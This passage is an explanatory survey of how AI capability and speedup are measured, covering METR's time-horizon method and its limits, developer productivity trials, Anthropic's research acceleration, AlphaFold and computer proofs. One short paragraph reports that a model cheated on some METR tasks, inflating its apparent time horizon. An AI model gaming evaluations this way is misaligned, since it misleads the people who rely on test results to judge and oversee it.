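| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined results rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which provoked Black into a small pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead.

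Four grandmasters is a tiny sample, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. The researchers compared the weaker AlphaZero they taught with a version that studied random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero knew from a few examples. It is much weaker evidence that people could learn the concepts that the filters removed.

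### Computer proofs before language models

Decades before language models began proving theorems, mathematicians were using computers for proofs that nobody could have completed by hand. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years.

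In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer checked that if every smaller map needs only four colours, so does any map containing the arrangement. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

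Many mathematicians disliked the computer proof of the four colour theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that since no one could survey the whole proof, accepting it meant trusting something like an experiment. Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt in 2005 with a formal proof, but it didn't help anyone understand why four colours are enough.

A more extreme example came in 2016. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as in 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham had asked whether one could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. Their program used symmetry and logic to rule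 out large groups of these colourings at once, which left about a trillion cases, and 800 processors checked those in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, which at six characters a word would take about ten thousand people a lifetime each to read.

People generally didn't credit the machines with insight for this kind of work, because mathematicians had found the ideas that made the problems finite and the computers did the checking. Mathematicians also learned little from the answer, since they can't work out what happens with three colours from knowing that 7,825 is the limit for two. People had reacted the same way to Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. Kasparov called it intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

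A computer also proved the Robbins conjecture by search, but it searched for an argument instead of checking every case. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students were among those who failed to find out. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that the three equations are enough, after running for about eight days. It combined equations to get new ones until it reached one that people had already shown would settle the question. The proof was short enough for people to verify by hand.

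AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, because its networks were much better at choosing which ones to examine. Knowing where to look is a large part of what people mean by insight, so the distinction between insight and checking every possibility is even less clear for AlphaGo than for Deep Blue.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories usually determine this shape by methods such as X-ray crystallography, which can take months or years for a single protein. Predicting it from the amino acid sequence alone would take far less time and money. Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years, using proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet released.

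CASP scores run from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best entrants scored about 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all the proteins was 92.4. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, whereas laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 in half a century. At six months each, determining 200 million structures in the laboratory would take a hundred million years of work.

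Chess programs had human champions to beat, but nobody could look at a chain of several hundred amino acids and work out its exact shape, so the human baseline for protein structure was a laboratory method. AlphaFold also depended on that method, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined. It is less reliable for proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape, and for the effects of small mutations. It gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps researchers decide what to check. But when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with crystallography data in 2023, they found errors even in some parts with high scores, and advised researchers to treat the predictions as hypotheses.

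## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete

Chess programs earn ratings by playing opponents, and researchers can check a predicted protein structure against one determined in a laboratory. Most office and research work has neither an opponent nor an agreed measure of accuracy. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, therefore rates tasks by how long they take people. An AI system's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The idea is close to Ngo's scale of *t*-AGIs, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits him with it.

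A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person rather than how long it takes the AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files contains a script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. A computer scores every task.

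METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the particular project. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

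Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability *p* that the agent completes a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*h* and *β* are the values that best fit that agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Elo formula for chess has the same form, with an opponent in place of the task.

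The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, *β* is about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and would complete about 89% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 100-hour tasks.

Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to any faulty ones.

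A 50% success rate is also an average, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As Ngo's critics had said, the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how difficult it will be for an AI.

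### From minutes to half a day

The time horizons of leading models grew from minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. The table combines METR's figures with those in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 to 6 minutes |
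| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3½ hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. When METR introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in early 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In the table, the horizon doubled about seven times in the 21 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the 89-day estimate.

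Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR considers the new set an improvement, but nobody has a rule for which tasks belong in such a set.

The number of tasks is also small. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, even by accident. One reply was that the evidence for exponential growth comes from six years of models and from similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the trend, but a weaker defence of any single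 model's score.

### Where the measurements run out

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because METR has to see a model fail to find the task length at which it starts failing. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, horizons of 20 and 60 hours fit the results almost equally well.

METR estimated that the next leading model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

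Even the lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. Measuring them much better would take many hours of human work. One person attempting a single task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours would spend about four-fifths as many hours as all the human attempts in the original study combined, and might fail.

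Failed human attempts do not count towards a task's length. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the two sets containing the longer tasks. Those who succeed are probably faster than average, so the recorded length may be shorter than the time a typical person would need. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the horizons, unless METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

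A task that everyone fails has no measured length. An unsolved problem has a place on the scale only if somebody guesses how long people would take to solve it. The method is therefore least informative where AI starts doing things that people have not done.

Comparing success rates directly avoids part of the problem. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a second curve to the human attempts and finds the longest tasks that a model completes more reliably than the people did. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But when two curves have similar slopes, a small change in either can greatly shift the point where they cross. Some of the people may also have given up on tasks they could have finished with more time or better pay. The faster trend is therefore considerably less certain than METR's,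 though the human attempts do show that people don't complete long tasks reliably either.

In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR published its newest results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are again estimates of how long people would need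 to complete them.

### Extending the line to a whole career

Suppose the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, about 167 times as long, after log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. It would reach a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, after about 12.7 doublings.

| Task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
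|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | about 30 months | about 52 months |
| 80,000 hours (a career) | about 51 months | about 89 months |

This calculation is not a forecast, because the doubling time could change. Forecasters have based predictions on the same trend, but they need a reason to think it will continue.

The projected date for the career-length task depends less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. If the true horizon in February was 5 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, every date in the four-month column would be about five months later. If it was 66 hours, every date would be about ten months earlier. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the career-length task by more than three years.

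A task that takes 80,000 hours is about the longest that one person could finish in a working life. On a chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, the trend line would rise past 80,000 hours just as it rose past 80 minutes, so someone watching only the chart couldn't tell when AI had passed the limit of what one person could do.

It is also unclear what would count as a task of that length. METR counts only work that people cannot easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Fixing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault is closer to a single long task. Ngo thought people could break up almost any project longer than a year. If he is right, there may be few indivisible tasks near the top of the scale, and many that look like 80,000 hours of work are jobs for a team. A system with a career-length horizon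 would then beat any individual at those jobs without necessarily beating a well-run company.

### The same models on everyday work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI could replace workers, because the tasks are so artificial and the people METR timed were such a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring and involve no colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while someone is working on the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

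METR also tried its method on repairs to its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. So a 12-hour horizon might mean 40 minutes to a little over two hours of work for someone who already knows the project.

Evidence from inside AI companies shows an even larger gap. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take employees around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The employees' familiarity with their work could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from vague instructions and from employees rejecting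 work that an automatic test would pass.

Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Progress on longer tasks looks better. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success on these tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, nearly tripled, from about 0.30 to 0.85. On METR's curve, with *β* at 0.86, a horizon that doubled every four months would produce almost the same increase over those seven months. AI agents may therefore be improving about as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, even if they are much worse at it.

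That comparison covers work that employees chose to give to an agent. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on *research judgement*, meaning skill in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up an approach. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The best designs had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, a change that is hard to express as a doubling time.

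### How smooth progress has been

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It doesn't require timing people. The statistical method treats a benchmark as more difficult if only strong models do well on it, and gives a model a higher score if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

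Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the index. He also reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is newer than the one for Claude Mythos Preview, but it depends on the relationship holding for tasks longer than those METR could measure well.

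Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had been steady on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later models. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast.

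WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training models for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The acceleration may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR more recently found that Anthropic's version of the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

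AI progress can jump when developers find a new method, yet still be gradual for people doing a particular job. On METR's curve, again with *β* at 0.86, the horizon has to grow 25-fold for success on a given task to rise from 20% to 80%. With a four-month doubling time, that takes about 19 months. During that time, workers would have a tool that sometimes did the task and sometimes failed.

Researchers at MIT found an even more gradual change when they asked workers to judge AI's answers on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. AI mostly improved steadily across tasks of all lengths, without the sudden surges they tested for, in which it quickly becomes good at a group of tasks it used to fail. Its success rate on tasks that take people three or four hours rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. On METR's curve, with a four-month doubling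 time, the rate would have reached about 90%.

The MIT results also show how much a time horizon depends on the type of work and on who grades it. In mid-2024 the best models had time horizons of minutes on METR's tasks, but they produced acceptable answers to half of MIT's much longer tasks. A business letter that takes a person hours to write may be acceptable despite small faults, whereas a single mistake can make a program fail its test.

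Gregory Lewis has raised a more basic objection to all claims of steady or accelerating progress, which is that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A degree is the same amount anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Time horizons have the same problem even though their units are hours. Going from one hour to two might be a much larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000, and drawing every doubling at the same height on a chart assumes that the gains are equal.

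This matters because stretching one part of a scale can turn a straight line into a curve without changing the order of the models. Progress that accelerates slowly on one scale can therefore be steady on another, equally reasonable scale. Some findings don't depend on the scale. If reasoning models take half as long as ordinary ones to get from one score to another, that remains true whatever numbers the two scores are given. It also remains true that an agent failed a certain task in 2024 and completed it in 2026. But whether AI's abilities are growing faster in general, and how far above people a system is once it has passed them, are very hard to determine because the answers depend on the scale.

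## How much AI speeds up work

A *speedup* is how many times faster work gets done with AI than without it. It depends partly on which tasks AI can complete, which a time horizon describes, but also on how much of their work people can hand over and how long they spend checking and correcting the results. The speedup for one task can be far larger than for a person's whole job or for an organisation. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

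### Randomised trials

The most reliable way to find out whether AI saves time is to let people use it on a random selection of their tasks and compare those with the rest. METR ran a trial like this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. As Second Thoughts' *AI Coding Tools Can Actually Reduce Productivity* (2025) explains, the developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take, mostly an hour or two. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers therefore couldn't save the easy tasks for AI, and METR used their predictions to adjust for differences in difficulty.

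Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the developers believed AI had reduced the time by about 20%.

The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI of early 2025 was least useful in these conditions. Some developers also had little practice with the tools. The slowdown finding is now out of date, but the misjudgement still matters because most later figures depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

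METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are also consistent with no effect, since the intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

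METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. With AI, all ten take 14.6 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial because they don't want to do them without AI, the measured saving is zero.

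*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by an outside analyst, tries to estimate how large the effect of such omissions might be. Assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect gave an overall speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data. METR also had trouble timing the work, since many developers now did something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls the trial method "now unreliable".

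The developers' reluctance shows that they expected AI to help, but it is weak evidence of a large speedup, because the developers in the first trial had also expected AI to help.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Another approach is to give people and AI the same task and compare what they achieve. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

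The figure of 52 measures how much faster the program runs, so it doesn't mean that a researcher with Claude works 52 times faster. It also depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training runs. The comparison with people is more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. But Anthropic doesn't say what a person could achieve in a month, so we can't conclude from this test that people would never reach 52.

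Optimising the program is a *well-specified task*, meaning one whose goal and test of success are fixed in advance. Anthropic also tried a more open research problem: whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Here too there was a score. Its lowest reference point was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and its highest was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap between them that a method closes:

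share closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that scored 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. Agents based on Claude closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. That is cheap for so much research time, since few companies could hire twenty AI researchers for a 40-hour week at that rate. But if the two human researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher per hour of work.

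The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. With a clear score, the agents could make progress by trying many things and keeping what worked, so the experiment provides much less evidence about research judgement.

Anthropic has tested one part of research judgement, the choice of what to do next. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. But the researchers had room to do better at these moments. At 127 other moments, when they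 had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were clearly improving, but these results don't show that they chose better than researchers overall.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Speeding up individual experiments doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR investigated whether it does so at Anthropic, using internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviews with about 15 staff.

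METR measured how quickly the models' scores were rising on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not how long anyone's work took. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader conclusion that the models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

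METR was confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in the research. On that estimate, using AI would alone have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI sped up the research mostly by assisting people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

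As with other indexes of this kind, the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check, and the units may not represent equal amounts of progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster.

Outsiders can't do much to settle these doubts. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, and it was willing to criticise Anthropic, saying that the company's public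 risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

### Estimates by workers and by AI

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure than METR. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

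METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, but Anthropic said the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

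Survey estimates of how much AI speeds up work depend heavily on how people interpret the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. For example, someone who uses AI to build an elaborate interactive chart in ten minutes may have saved a day, but the project might have done nearly as well without the chart.

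METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

AI can do the estimating instead. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven employees working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work, and METR compared that with the time the employees had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times per person. The person with the largest savings averaged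 more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half.

METR treats these figures as rough upper limits on how much more productive the employees were. The model's estimates were usually higher than people's, and the transcripts leave out everything the employees did without Claude Code, including meetings. The transcripts also include work that nobody would have done by hand.

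### Why 12 times faster can mean twice as fast

Most of these numbers can be true at once. Suppose AI makes 60% of a hypothetical company's work 12 times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A job that used to take ten hours now takes 4.5, with half an hour for the part that AI speeds up and four hours for the rest. The whole job is about 2.2 times faster.

In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the original work *s* times faster, then

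overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much faster a computer would run if they improved only part of it.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that part goes 12 times faster | Overall speedup if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 100% | 12 | no limit |

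In the 60% case, making AI twice as fast would raise the overall speedup only from 2.2 to 2.4, while extending its help from 60% to 80% of the work would raise the speedup to 3.75. So once AI does its part quickly, the overall speedup depends mostly on how much of the remaining work it can take on. At Anthropic, engineers already merge so much more code that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

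The calculation is easy to get wrong because *p* is a share of the work as it was before AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who now spends four hours a day coding with AI, at 4 times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Those eight hours produce what used to take 20, so the speedup is 2.5. If coding had instead taken up half of the *old* working day, the same fourfold speedup in coding would cut eight hours of work to five, an overall speedup of 1.6. People who think about how they spend their time now will usually get the higher figure.

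Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026) tried to allow for changes in the mix, starting from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI took over much of the coding. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is

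output = √(amount of code × amount of other work)

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code can replace other work quite easily or hardly at all. Other METR staff disagreed with some of his assumptions.

An increase in code can overstate the increase in useful work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, and some of the new code at Anthropic may be for tools nobody really needs. Kwa got a range of about 1.8 to 2.1 after allowing for longer code and for AI speeding up important code less than trivial code. His central guess was around 2.5.

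AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and this doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much with the same computing power, research goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

The same rule can be used to check the polls. If researchers were 12 times as productive, research would go about 3.9 times faster, which is above the range METR thought likely. METR's estimates imply that AI contributed a factor of 1.7, which would require researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive, close to Kwa's guess. This agreement may be partly luck, because the rule is a guess and Anthropic was already using some AI in the period METR took as its starting point. Still, the evidence from code and test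 scores fits individual speedups of two or three times much better than 12.

### When a speedup becomes a new ability

Saving time sometimes lets people do work they otherwise couldn't. Suppose a repair would take an engineer 8,000 hours at $100 an hour and would be worth $100,000 to the company. (These figures are also invented, and they leave out the cost of the AI.) Without AI, the repair costs $800,000, so the company doesn't do it. Making the work 2, 4 or 7 times faster doesn't change that, but once the speedup passes 8, the repair costs less than it is worth and the company goes ahead.

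The change is abrupt for that repair, but every job has its own threshold, so the range of work a company can afford widens gradually as AI improves.

Claude's 800 software fixes appear to have crossed this kind of threshold. The engineer's estimate of four years comes to about 8,000 hours, or ten hours per fix. Anthropic says a person would have needed that long because fixing other people's bugs means keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind. But the METR trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. If the true figure were one year, Anthropic might well have given the job to a person, and Claude would only have finished it sooner.

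Several sources suggest that people often use AI for work they would not otherwise have done, though few of these jobs are as big. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and speculative experiments. The figure is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose among ranges 20 percentage points wide. METR found a higher share in a tiny sample, where one employee judged that 3.5 of eight pieces of work, accounting for about 47% of the estimated time without AI, would not have existed otherwise.

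Epoch AI looked for days on which engineers produced more than a person could without AI. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and had three language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, an engineer's estimated total for the day exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. But the three models' estimates often differed by a factor of two or more, and without AI the engineers would have built something smaller.

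That last problem affects every count of hours saved. In the repair example, a tenfold speedup would cut the cost to $80,000 and leave the company $20,000 better off, but counting the human hours saved would put the benefit at $720,000. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs like this, which people do only because AI has made them cheap and which add much less value than the hours saved would suggest.

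METR (2026) uses an example to show how much measures of AI speedup can differ. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on code changes, which take five hours each. When AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the engineer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

- Yesterday's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so on the old tasks the speedup is 1.67.
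- Today's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so on the new tasks the speedup is 3.
- If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), it has risen 2.24 times.

Under fairly general assumptions, the gain in value from AI lies between the speedup on the tasks people did before they had it and the speedup on the tasks they do now. Estimates based on current tasks, including METR's from transcripts and Epoch AI's from Codex, therefore probably overstate the gain in value. Estimates based on earlier tasks leave out the benefit of taking on new work.

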